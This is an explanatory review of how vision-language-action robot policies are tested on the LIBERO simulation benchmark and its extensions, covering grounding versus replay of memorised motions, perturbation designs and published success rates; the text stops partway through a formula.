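# Testing robot foundation models under accumulating changes to layout, objects and instructions

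## Background: robot models that follow instructions, and how they are tested

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Researchers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. They hope a single network can then do many tasks on request, including tasks with objects and layouts that were not in the recordings.

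Most tests of that hope take place in simulation, because trials on real robots are expensive and hard to repeat exactly. The most widely used simulated test is LIBERO, a set of household tasks for one robot arm. Several current models succeed on it in more than 95% of attempts. But according to *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies have repeatedly found that success falls sharply after fairly small changes to the test, such as a new position for the target object.

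### What a VLA model takes in and puts out

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, give a compact formal description. At time *t* the model receives an observation

*o*ₜ = [*I*₁, …, *I*ₙ, *ℓ*, *q*ₜ],

where *I*₁ to *I*ₙ are the current camera images (two or three per robot), *ℓ* is the instruction and *q*ₜ is the list of the robot's joint angles. The output is an action chunk, the next *H* actions in order:

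*A*ₜ = [*a*ₜ, *a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*ₜ₊*H*₋₁].

The network learns the distribution *p*(*A*ₜ | *o*ₜ), which describes the movements a demonstrator would probably have made next, given the images, instruction and arm position.

For the arm in LIBERO, one action is seven numbers: three move the gripper, three turn it, and one opens or closes it. They normally describe a change from the current pose, but some models output a target pose instead, including the version of X-VLA fine-tuned in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026). Models also differ in chunk length, the number of actions they predict at once. Black and colleagues used 50 actions for their own tasks, while Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, used 8 for LIBERO and had the robot carry out all eight before the model received new images.

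Roboticists use the word policy for the trained model that chooses the robot's next action. A general-purpose VLA model seldom makes a good policy for a new robot or set of tasks straight away, so its users fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through the task. Each recording pairs what the cameras showed at each moment with what the person did next. Training on these pairs, called behavioural cloning, adjusts the network until its output is close to the person's action. Fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training. OpenVLA, the model that Kim and colleagues started from, had learned from about a million recorded robot episodes, and they fine-tuned it on about 500 demonstrations for each group of LIBERO tasks.

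Models differ in how they measure closeness to the demonstration during training. Kim and colleagues minimise the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the predicted numbers and the demonstrated ones. Black and colleagues use flow matching. They blend each demonstrated chunk with random noise and train the network to output the direction that leads from the noise back to the demonstration. At run time the model starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the learned direction. The starting noise is different each time, so such a policy can succeed on one run and fail on the next from the same starting state. Both losses measure the distance between two motions, not whether the network used the instruction.

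Five models appear repeatedly in the tests below. Wang and colleagues describe each as a vision-language model with an action head, a component that turns the model's internal representation into motions.

- OpenVLA-OFT is Kim and colleagues' version of OpenVLA, with about 7.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which outputs a whole chunk of actions in one pass.
- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to a smaller network of 300 million parameters that produces actions by flow matching.
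- π0.5 is its successor, at about 4.1 billion parameters, with training that also draws on internet data and on planning of sub-tasks.
- GR00T is a family of open models for humanoid robots, also with flow matching; the version in LIBERO-X is N1.5.
- X-VLA is a transformer for use across different robot bodies.

### One attempt, from instruction to verdict

A rollout is one attempt at one task from one starting state. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) prints the complete file that defines one kitchen task for the simulator. The instruction is "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", and the table holds a wooden cabinet, a black bowl and a plate. The file gives each object a small region in which it may start. The bowl's region is a square about 5 centimetres on a side, and the cabinet's is about 2 centimetres on a side. Each object always starts at the same angle.

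The simulator places the objects and renders the camera images. The policy receives the images, the instruction and the state of the arm, and returns a chunk of actions. The simulator moves the arm accordingly, computes what happens to anything the arm touches, and renders new images. This loop repeats until the task is complete or time runs out.

The verdict comes from the success predicate, the rule by which the simulator decides that a task is complete. For the kitchen task the rule has two parts, and both must hold at once:

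```
Open(top drawer)  and  In(bowl, top drawer)
```

Liu and colleagues write the success test as a function *g* that maps each state of the simulated world to 0 or 1. A rollout succeeds if *g* equals 1 at some step within the time limit, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

A rule of this kind gives no partial credit, so a robot that opens the drawer and then drops the bowl beside it scores the same as a robot that never moves. A robot that sweeps the plate off the table on its way to the drawer can still succeed, because the rule doesn't mention the plate. The rule also checks only where things are, so the result doesn't show why the arm went to the bowl. It may have gone there because the instruction mentioned a bowl, or because every demonstration in that kitchen began with a reach to that spot.

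### The original LIBERO benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and researchers measure how much earlier skills help with new ones and how many earlier skills the robot forgets. LIBERO has 130 tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. VLA researchers use only four suites of ten tasks each, and they don't train on the tasks in sequence. They fine-tune a model on the demonstrations for one suite, or for all four together, and then test it on the same tasks.

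| Suite | Common to the ten tasks | Different from task to task | Time limit (control steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The objects, and the goal of putting a bowl on a plate | Which of two identical bowls to take, told apart by position | 220 |
| Object | Picking up one object and placing it | The object | 280 |
| Goal | The objects and their arrangement | What the robot should do with them | 300 |
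| Long | Long sequences of actions | Scene, objects and goal | 520 |

The time limits come from *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026). Each task has 50 released starting states, so a full test of a policy takes 4 × 10 × 50 = 2,000 rollouts.

The suite names can be misleading. The layouts in "Spatial" differ between its ten tasks, but the policy has practised all ten, so the suite does not test whether it copes with new layouts. The changes between training and test are much smaller, mostly shifts in where the objects start. Wang and colleagues add that demonstrations of the same task follow very similar paths, and that a scene in the original data usually comes with only one task or a few. A policy can therefore often succeed by recognising which known situation it is in and repeating the matching motion.

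### How high the scores now are, and what a very small policy shows

In early 2025 Kim and colleagues reported that OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97.1% across the four suites, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA with its original fine-tuning method and 94.2% for π0. Sawada and Kasahara have since rerun released models over all 2,000 starting states. They measured 96.2% for π0.5 and 96.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, a difference of ten rollouts.

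SmolVLA, a compact model of 450 million parameters, scored lower in the same rerun, at 76.35%, though its released version had received only an eighth of the training behind its published score. But the leading models have little room left to improve, and random variation in training is about as large as that room. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) trained one small policy three times with different random seeds and got averages from 94.60% to 96.75%. If a new model beats an old one by half a point on LIBERO, the difference may be due to the random seed.

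The most informative score in the rerun came from the smallest released model in MINERVA, a family of policies that Sendai and colleagues made as small as they could while still solving LIBERO. The model has 0.54 million parameters, roughly one for every 7,700 in π0.5. Sawada and Kasahara measured it at 93.9%, which is 2.3 points below π0.5 and somewhat below the 95.75% its developers reported.

MINERVA receives a task number instead of a free-form instruction and looks it up in a table of 40 learned entries, one for each LIBERO task. It therefore cannot accept a new task or interpret a reworded instruction. It still needs the images to find the object and guide the gripper to it. MINERVA scores in the nineties, so a policy can reach that level on LIBERO when the instruction only identifies which of the 40 tasks to perform.

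Sendai and colleagues tested whether the policy relies on the task number to identify the task. They took a trained policy of about one million parameters and, without changing its weights, swapped the task numbers within each suite so that every task ran under another task's number. Success fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. When they instead gave all ten tasks in a suite the first task's number, success was about 10% on Spatial, Goal and Long, as one would expect if only the first task succeeded. Success was higher on Object, presumably because its scenes look different enough for the policy to identify the task from the images.

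Liu and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2023. They found no statistically significant difference between policies given an encoding of the full instruction and policies given an encoding of a label such as "Task 5".

π0.5's score of 96.2% on LIBERO doesn't show whether it uses its instructions, since MINERVA does without them. A large model may well understand far more than LIBERO tests. The score is evidence of competent visual control on familiar tasks, and the Long suite still separates policies to some extent. When Sendai and colleagues shrank their policy to 0.24 million parameters, it kept 95.2% on Spatial but fell to 73.0% on Long.

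### Changing the test

A tester has to change the scene and the instruction to learn whether a policy uses them. A perturbation is a controlled change to the scene, the observations, the robot or the instruction, made to see how the policy responds.

Three perturbations can be applied to the kitchen task described earlier. The first moves the bowl some way outside its usual 5-centimetre square. The second adds a similar bowl to the table, dark grey where the original is black. The third rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. Every version of the instruction, including the original, should say "the black bowl", because "the bowl" would be ambiguous with two bowls on the table. The success predicate stays the same throughout and requires the drawer to be open with the original bowl, not the grey one, inside it.

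A single-factor test applies one kind of perturbation at a time. The tester runs the robot with the bowl moved, then with the bowl back in its place and the grey bowl beside it, then with the original scene and the reworded instruction. The tester compares each result with the result for the unchanged kitchen, so a drop in performance points to one kind of change.

A cumulative test has several levels, each of which keeps the perturbations of the level below and adds another. Level 1 moves the black bowl, level 2 adds the grey bowl, and level 3 rewords the instruction. The success rate at level 3 therefore reflects all three changes combined. A policy that fails at level 1 because it reaches for the black bowl's old position will probably fail at the later levels too, even if it handles rewording well.

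Most extensions of LIBERO have mainly varied one factor at a time. LIBERO-Plus, for example, contains 10,030 altered versions of the 40 tasks, sorted by seven kinds of change, although its developers also tried some changes in pairs. LIBERO-X adds changes cumulatively over five levels, from small shifts in position to reworded instructions. LIBERO-CTRL, built by Sawada and Kasahara, applies six kinds of change to the same starting states, first one at a time and then all at once.

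## Deciding what to test: success without reading the scene or the instruction

A high score on LIBERO is usually presented as evidence that the policy chooses its actions based on what its cameras show and what the instruction refers to in that scene. Roboticists call this grounding. To check this claim, a tester needs another explanation for the same score, and a change to the scene or instruction for which the two explanations predict different results.

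The rival explanation is replay, in which the policy recognises a familiar situation and produces the movement that goes with it, regardless of what is on the table this time. A policy that did this would do well on standard LIBERO, where the test scenes hardly differ from the demonstrations.

### Why the demonstrations fit both explanations

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, put the contrast into two formulas. Let *s* be the scene, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the movement. A grounded policy has the form

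π(*a* | *s*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *g*(*s*, *r*(*ℓ*))),

where *r*(*ℓ*) is the thing the instruction refers to and *g* locates it in the scene. If the thing moves, the movement changes. A replaying policy has the form

π(*a* | *s*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *k*(*ℓ*)),

where *k*(*ℓ*) is the demonstrated task whose instruction most resembles the one given. The scene has dropped out of the formula. This is an idealisation, since real policies still use their cameras to guide the gripper.

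In LIBERO's demonstrations, the instruction *ℓ* leaves almost no uncertainty about which task *T* to perform. Chen and colleagues write this as *H*(*T* | *ℓ*) ≈ 0, where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The scene *s* also identifies the task, so *H*(*T* | *s*) ≈ 0, except in the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene. A policy could therefore use the instruction, the scene, or both to select which demonstration to replay.

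The training loss doesn't separate the explanations either. Under flow matching, the ideal output of the network is the average direction from the noise *a*₀ to the demonstrated movement *a*, given everything the network receives:

*v*\* = E[*a* − *a*₀ | *a*_τ, τ, *s*, *ℓ*],

where *a*_τ is the blend of noise and movement at step τ. If the instruction almost fixes the demonstrated movement, this average barely changes when *k*(*ℓ*) takes the place of *s* and *ℓ*. A network that chooses its movement from the instruction alone can then reach nearly the lowest possible loss.

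### What each explanation predicts

A changed scene or instruction can separate the two. The predictions below assume that a familiar scene triggers the replay.

| Change | Grounded policy | Replaying policy |
|---|---|---|
| Target moved within reach | Goes to the new position and succeeds | Goes to the old position and fails |
| Target replaced by an unrelated object | Leaves the replacement alone | Picks up the replacement |
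| Target removed | Does not grasp at the empty spot | Closes the gripper on air |
| Instruction made meaningless | Has no basis for choosing a task | Performs the practised task |
| Instruction reworded, same meaning | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Instruction asks for another object in the scene | Fetches the other object | Fetches the original object |

Rewording the instruction alone cannot distinguish the two policies, because both succeed. If the robot carries on when the target is removed or replaced, or when the instruction is scrambled, this is weaker evidence than it looks that the policy ignores the scene or the instruction. The demonstrations never show a robot declining to act, so a policy trained on them has had no chance to learn to stop. Given a meaningless instruction, a policy may also perform the only task it has practised in that scene, and it may still use the images well in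 doing so.

Moving the target and asking for a different object are better tests because each has a correct action that the success predicate can check.

If the instruction triggers the replay instead, the last prediction changes, and the policy may perform another practised task whose wording resembles the new request.

### LIBERO-PRO, and a fault in its code

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried the first four changes in the table. One LIBERO task is to put salad dressing in a basket. When they put alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stands, the arm picked up the soup. When they took the salad dressing away, the arm went to the usual spot and grasped at nothing. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still fetched the salad dressing.

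Another test moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded beyond 0.2 units (presumably metres), while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4. The arm tended to go to the object's old position, as expected if the models were replaying motions from training.

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark changes five things: the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. Each policy gets 50 attempts per task. Policies that scored above 90% on standard LIBERO nearly all failed when objects changed position or the task changed. π0.5 was one exception, succeeding in 38% of attempts on LIBERO-Goal under position changes, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Zhou and colleagues concluded that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorisation. Their account of wording changes is inconsistent,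 because the introduction describes severe sensitivity to minimal paraphrases while the results section describes apparent stability and attributes it to overfitting.

The instruction tests had a more basic problem, a fault in the released code that Chen and colleagues describe and the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged. LIBERO-PRO stores each changed instruction inside the task file, but the evaluation script took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the original. In the rewording test, the policy therefore received the original wording, so the test didn't measure the effect of rewording. In the changed-task test, the policy received the old request while the simulator scored the new one, so even a perfect policy would have failed. The published scores for these two tests presumably carry the fault. Zhou and colleagues also don't describe checking that the meaningless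 instructions reached the policy, so that demonstration needs repeating.

Chen and colleagues corrected the script and ran 500 attempts per suite and condition. They also checked that the changed tasks were feasible, using a script that read the target's name from the delivered instruction, took the object's true position from the simulator and carried out the pick-and-place. It completed 90 of 100 attempts at the changed tasks in the Object suite, compared with 11% for π0.5.

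Success rates in the corrected test (%):

| Policy and suite | Unchanged | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| π0.5, Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| π0.5, Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| π0.5, Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Spatial | 93.6 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
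| GR00T-N1.7, Object | 95.6 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Goal | 94.2 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Long | 89.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

The finding about positions still holds. The fault never affected that test, and the new figure of 34.2% for π0.5 on Goal is close to the original 38%. The weakness on changed tasks also remains, now on a test that a competent robot could pass, although π0.5 does better than the near-total failure originally reported. Both policies handle rewording well, losing at most 4.8 points in any suite.

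The simplest version of replay, in which the policy follows a fixed path and ignores language, doesn't fit these results. π0.5 usually followed a target that had shifted by 10 centimetres, but often went for the wrong object when two objects had swapped places. When Chen and colleagues altered instructions on Goal and watched the rollouts, the policy frequently performed a different practised task, so the instruction must have had some influence. They conclude that the policy selects a familiar behaviour and then uses its cameras to carry it out. A small shift of the target is therefore a weak test of grounding. Swapping the target with another object is a stronger test, because the policy can mistakenly pick up the object now at the target's old position.

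Chen and colleagues then tested whether the training data cause the problem. Raising the amount of original data from 25% to 100% added repetitions of the same movements but didn't help. Success on swapped positions and changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below the score without changes in every suite. They also added mirrored or shifted scenes, in which the same instruction requires a different movement, and trained on each scene together with its counterpart. These demonstrations contradict a simple lookup from instruction to movement, and they raised π0.5's average success on swapped positions from 36% to 59%.

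### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a version by Fei and colleagues was published at CVPR in 2026) compared many more kinds of change. The researchers generated 500 altered instances for each of seven factors in each of the four LIBERO suites, 14,000 in all. They then removed those that all or most of their baseline policies solved and balanced the rest, which left 10,030.

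The table gives success rates in per cent on the final benchmark, with scores on standard LIBERO for comparison. "OFT" stands for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Factor | What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | OFT without wrist camera | OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard LIBERO | 76.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 |
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the fixed camera | 0.8 | 13.8 | 10.4 | 56.4 |
| Robot | Starting joint angles | 3.5 | 6.0 | 38.7 | 31.9 |
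| Language | Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 8.1 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 88.7 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 34.8 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Noise | Blur, fog and distortion in the images | 15.2 | 79.0 | 49.9 | 75.8 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new pose for the target | 28.5 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| All instances | | 15.6 | 53.6 | 55.8 | 69.6 |

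In Fei and colleagues' first analysis, before they removed the easy instances, camera changes lowered the average performance of their ten policies by about 62 points, and new starting poses lowered it by about 60. No other factor lowered it by more than 40. Their explanation is that both changes demand spatial reasoning, unlike surface changes such as light and texture.

The two losses probably have different causes. Moving the camera doesn't change the correct arm movement, so a policy that replayed a stored movement would lose nothing as long as it still recognised the scene. The heavy losses suggest that these policies convert positions in the image into movements in a way they learned from one fixed viewpoint. OpenVLA-OFT does far better with a wrist camera than without one, and a wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view doesn't depend on where the fixed camera stands. Fei and colleagues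 confirmed that the policies need their cameras by sending them black images. Success fell almost to zero when every image was black, but it stayed between 43% and 67% for three policies when only the fixed camera's images were black.

A new starting pose changes the correct movement. LIBERO actions mostly describe changes from the current pose, so an arm that starts elsewhere and replays the usual actions will miss by roughly the initial offset. A policy that replays memorised movements should therefore succeed less often, but a policy that uses the scene and instruction might also fail if it had practised from only one starting pose.

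Results from further training support the idea that data coverage matters. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories with altered scenes, views and wording but no altered starting poses. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success under new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera positions in training differed from those in the test by just 5 degrees, so the 92.8% shows good performance near practised views but is weak evidence of performance from distant ones.

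The ranking of factors also depends on how large each change is. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera up to twice as far away and swings it by up to 75 degrees, and there is no common scale for comparing that with a change in joint angles. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to LIBERO-PRO with several of the same authors, reports 66.5% for OpenVLA-OFT under its changes to the robot's starting state and calibration, about twice the figure in LIBERO-Plus. A claim that policies are most sensitive to one factor should include the range of values tested.

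A single score for layout can also hide the result that matters most for grounding. When Fei and colleagues split layout changes into two kinds, they found that adding objects to the table lowered several policies' performance only slightly, while changing the target's pose lowered it much more. They took this as a sign that the policies had learned where targets usually are. Most of the added objects came from a general collection and need not resemble the target, so the small drop doesn't show that a policy can tell similar objects apart.

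Policies have since improved on LIBERO-Plus without training on its altered scenes. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy only on standard LIBERO. It scored 77.3% over all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus instances, against 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT and 15.6% for OpenVLA. The policy stores and reuses internal states from successful attempts, and the same kind of policy without that memory scored 4.1 points lower. Such an average can rise without any gain in grounding, because five of the seven factors leave the required movement unchanged.

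### Does a small loss under rewording mean that a policy ignores language?

The ten policies tested by Fei and colleagues lost an average of 25.3 points when the instructions were reworded. Only new backgrounds caused a smaller loss. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 16 points, although some of the new instructions were very odd, such as one that calls a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the policy understands varied language, it picks out keywords, or it makes little use of the instruction. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because some rewordings replaced the key nouns.

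They then gave policies a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite hardly changed, and they report a significant fall only on Long. Next they changed the requested object and the success predicate together, so that a robot trained to fetch alphabet soup now had to fetch the tomato sauce beside it. Success dropped almost to zero, and in most of the rollouts they examined, the robot still fetched the original object.

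There is good evidence that OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction on the Object suite, because it succeeds without one and fails when the instruction asks for something new. The scenes in that suite reveal the task, so the policy could learn to succeed without using the instruction. The blank-instruction result for the Goal suite is harder to explain, because its tasks all share a scene that doesn't show which task to perform.

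π0 and OpenVLA respond to the wording of their instructions, though not always correctly, so the broader conclusion that almost all of the models ignore their instructions goes too far. Rewording the instructions lowers π0's success from 94.2% to 58.8% and OpenVLA's from 76.5% to 23.0%, but it would not harm a policy that ignored language. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) gives a similar result for GR00T-N1.7 at three levels of severity. The model's success stays between 61% and 62% as the paraphrases get stronger but falls from 61% to 42.5% as spelling mistakes accumulate, so the text does affect which actions the model chooses. Success also falls from 63% to 29% as the camera moves further, and from 59.5% to 16.5% as errors grow in the reported pose of the gripper.

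A policy can also be designed to resist rewording. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes w²VLA, in which a planner turns the instruction into simpler steps, so the network that moves the arm doesn't receive the unusual wording. It scores 88.6% on the reworded instructions of LIBERO-Plus, with no loss. The same policy scores 67.3% under layout changes and 9.8% under camera changes, so how well a policy handles rewording doesn't indicate how well it will handle a new view.

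A small drop in performance under rewording can therefore occur because the policy ignores the instruction, because it understands language well, or because a separate component standardises the wording. Goal-changing instructions, which ask for a different feasible result in the same scene, distinguish the first case from the other two. A test that includes paraphrases should also include these instructions, in scenes where the original task remains possible. Otherwise, a policy that ignores the instruction may earn a top score for robust language understanding.

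### Ignoring what matters and failing on what does not

*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes high-scoring policies that keep doing the same thing when the meaning of the task changes, yet break when something trivial in the surroundings changes. Replaying a learned movement in response to a familiar cue could explain both failures. The policy would repeat the movement whenever the cue is intact, even if the task now requires a different one, and would fail when a change disturbs the cue or the visual guidance, even if the movement is still right.

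The paper's benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, tests policies under familiar conditions, then for "compositional generalisation", and then in new domains. The best policy, π0.5, scored 64.0% on the spatial part of the compositional test and 21.2% on the task part. The 21.2% is close to π0.5's 26% average on changed tasks in the corrected LIBERO-PRO results, although the two benchmarks build their tasks differently.

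A tester should therefore report results separately for changes that leave the correct action the same and changes that require a new one, which Chen and colleagues call nuisance and counterfactual perturbations. If the two are averaged together, a model that repeats the same action regardless of the change can offset its failures on the second kind with its successes on the first.

Newer policies still show the gap. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks. MolmoAct2 succeeded in 97.2% of unchanged attempts and 94.6% of those with altered wording, but in 63.8% under the group of changes that includes new poses for the object and its destination. LingBot-VA, which also predicts how the scene will develop, succeeded in 98.5%, 97.1% and 52.2%, respectively.

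LIBERO-Pro2.0 draws a more cautious conclusion from such failures than the original paper did. It repeats the examples of the replaced or missing target, the meaningless instruction and the moved object, but says that these behaviours "do not by themselves establish memorization". A robot may also fail on a moved object because of poor execution. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested VLA models on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar situations they often attempted the right action but carried it out badly. The success predicate counts both a fumbled grasp at the right object and a reach to the object's old position as failures, so a test of grounding also has to record which object or position the arm went to.

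## Choosing the design: separate, accumulating and matched changes

After picking several kinds of perturbation, a tester must decide which to apply together. This choice limits what the results can show, because the tester cannot later analyze conditions that were never run.

### Four designs and their costs

Let *k* be the number of kinds of perturbation, each at one fixed strength. A condition is one set of perturbations, possibly empty, applied to every task. The last column of the table uses *k* = 4 with 40 tasks and 10 rollouts per task, so each condition takes 400 rollouts.

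| Design | What the results show | Conditions | Rollouts for *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-factor: no change, then each change alone | What each change costs by itself | *k* + 1 | 2,000 |
| Cumulative: no change, then levels that each add one change | How many changes the policy can take in that order | *k* + 1 | 2,000 |
| Single-factor plus one simultaneous condition | Whether a policy that copes with each change also copes with all of them together | *k* + 2 | 2,400 |
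| All combinations | What each change costs in the presence of any of the others | 2ᵏ | 6,400 |

The first three designs need relatively few conditions even as *k* grows, but in the last design the number of conditions doubles with each added perturbation. LIBERO-CTRL needs 8 conditions for its six kinds of change, while testing all combinations would need 64.

Any of these designs works better with matched configurations, and matching adds no rollouts. In a matched configuration, the same task, starting state and perturbation values recur across conditions. Suppose a policy fails in 80 of 400 rollouts when the target moves, and in 80 of 400 when a similar object appears. With matched starting states, the tester can see whether the same 80 cases failed both times or different ones did. If they were the same, that would suggest some scenes are simply hard.

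### LIBERO-X: five levels in a fixed order

LIBERO-X, presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, is the main example of a cumulative design. Its levels are:

1. Small shifts: objects start slightly away from their positions in training.
2. Larger shifts: objects start much further away.
3. Rearranged layout: objects trade places, and irrelevant objects join them.
4. Changed or unseen objects: colour, texture and size vary, the target may belong to an unfamiliar category, and lookalikes appear.
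5. Reworded instructions: the wording changes but the requested result doesn't.

Level 1 stays close to the training scenes and serves as the reference in place of a separate unperturbed condition, so the five levels correspond to *k* + 1 with *k* = 4. The steps differ in kind, because level 2 only enlarges the change made at level 1, while levels 3 and 4 each introduce several changes at once.

Wang and colleagues also label every task by its type of interaction, number of subtasks, spatial relations and relevant object attributes. A tester can then split the result for one level into groups, such as one-step and three-step tasks, without running more tests, although each group contains fewer tasks than the full level.

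They prefer levels to separate tests for two reasons. A robot at work meets several changes at once, and separate tests never show how it copes with them together. Separate tests also don't progress from easy to hard, so they can't show how performance declines as scenes become more complex.

The first reason is a good argument for including a combined condition, but it doesn't justify leaving out the single changes or choosing any particular order of levels. Testing each change separately and adding one condition with all the changes together would also address it.

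LIBERO-Plus derives its difficulty levels from the average results of several models. Wang and colleagues object that this can introduce bias and is hard to interpret. An instance counts as difficult because the chosen models failed on it, so a different set of models could produce a different ranking. For example, if most of the chosen models lacked a wrist camera, changes to the fixed camera would look harder than they are for policies that have one. A tester also can't learn from the label what makes an instance difficult.

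Levels defined by construction avoid this, since the designer fixes them before running any model. But each level is not guaranteed to be harder than the one below, because some perturbations make the task easier. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that enlarging the object the robot handles left success unchanged or raised it, as a bigger object is often easier to pick up or scoop.

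### What a fixed order costs

In a cumulative test, each perturbation after the first appears only on top of the earlier ones, which can matter a lot. Suppose that in the kitchen task, a policy puts the black bowl in the drawer in 90% of attempts when nothing has changed, 30% when only the bowl has moved, 60% when only a grey bowl has been added beside it, and 20% with both changes.

| Order | Cost of moving the bowl | Cost of adding the grey bowl | Total |
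|---|---|---|---|
| Move first, then grey bowl | 60 points | 10 points | 70 points |
| Grey bowl first, then move | 40 points | 30 points | 70 points |

Both orders end at the same success rate, but the grey bowl appears to cause a small drop in one and a large drop in the other. Both figures are correct because they measure the bowl's effect in different kitchens.

A tester could average the points lost to each change over all possible orders, which here gives 50 points for the move and 20 for the grey bowl. Four changes can be added in 24 orders, and the average requires results for all 16 combinations.

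LIBERO-X tests rewording only in scenes that already include the changes from the four earlier levels, so its results can't show how much rewording alone would lower the success rate in an ordinary scene. If few attempts still succeed at level 4, even a severe weakness to rewording would produce only a small further drop in that rate.

A level can also introduce a change meant for a later level. In one LIBERO-X example, the target is a green bowl up to level 3 and a tin of tomato sauce at level 4. The instruction has to name the new target, so the policy receives unfamiliar wording one level before the language level.

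A cumulative test with four changes already includes the unperturbed condition, the first change alone and all four together. Also testing each of the other three changes alone brings the total to 2*k* = 8 conditions, or 3,200 rollouts. This design needs half as many rollouts as testing every combination, and it shows how much each change reduces performance both alone and at its place in the order.

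### Single changes plus everything at once

Colosseum V2 adds a combined condition to the single-factor design. It has 28 tasks for robots with one or two arms, and 19 perturbation conditions. Eleven of these change the scene's appearance, add distracting objects or move the camera. Four change the instruction, and three change object sizes or starting poses. The last, called All, applies the perturbations together.

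Some changes cannot be combined. A robot can receive only one of the four language conditions at a time: a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random English words or no instruction. The choice determines what the combined condition, All, measures, since only the paraphrase still asks for the original task. A combined condition needs a list of the changes it includes, and each change should leave the task possible.

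The results for single changes show why a combined score is not enough. Morgan and colleagues trained π0.5 and ACT, a smaller policy without large-scale pre-training, on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task. They then ran 200 attempts for each combination of task and perturbation. Visual changes lowered ACT's success by about 29% on average and π0.5's by 8% to 10%.

Language changes had the opposite pattern. ACT's results barely changed under any of them, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it does not use the instruction. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its unperturbed success rate with a paraphrase, 72% with no instruction, 88% with another task's instruction and 91% with random words. Testing only under All would not have distinguished these weaknesses if both policies had failed.

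Testing a combined condition also requires a high enough success rate without perturbations. On unperturbed two-armed tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 12.6% of attempts, so no perturbation, single or combined, could lower its average by more than 12.6 percentage points. Morgan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by excluding tasks with less than 10% unperturbed success from their averages for each perturbation.

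The number of rollouts may matter less than it once did, because Colosseum V2 runs many simulated scenes in parallel on graphics processors. Testing all 28 tasks under 20 conditions, including the unperturbed one, takes 112,000 attempts if each task is tried 200 times per condition. Morgan and colleagues report that an evaluation on this scale takes less than half a day.

### Screening the combinations

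Even a fast simulator can't test every combination of many factors that each have several values. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) started with 11 factors in three categories: visual information, spatial structure and control of the arm. With just one value per factor, either applied or not, there would already be 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, and they had 268 values to choose from. They reduced these to three combinations in two stages.

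The first stage was a single-factor test of each of the 268 values on 18 selected scenarios. It used two reference policies, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, which had performed best without perturbations. The measure for each result was retention, the success rate under perturbation divided by the unperturbed success rate. This identified the most harmful values and those that best separated the two policies.

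In the second stage, they tried the seven combinations of categories, and then 15 combinations of factors. Within each set of categories, they started with the least harmful factor from each category and added others in order of increasing harm. They rejected any combination on which both reference policies scored zero, because it could not reveal differences between policies.

To choose among the rest, they calculated for each policy the degradation *D* = 1 − *R*, where *R* is retention as a fraction, with negative values set to zero. They then took the harmonic mean of the two degradations,

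*D*-HM = 2 / (1/*D*₁ + 1/*D*₂),

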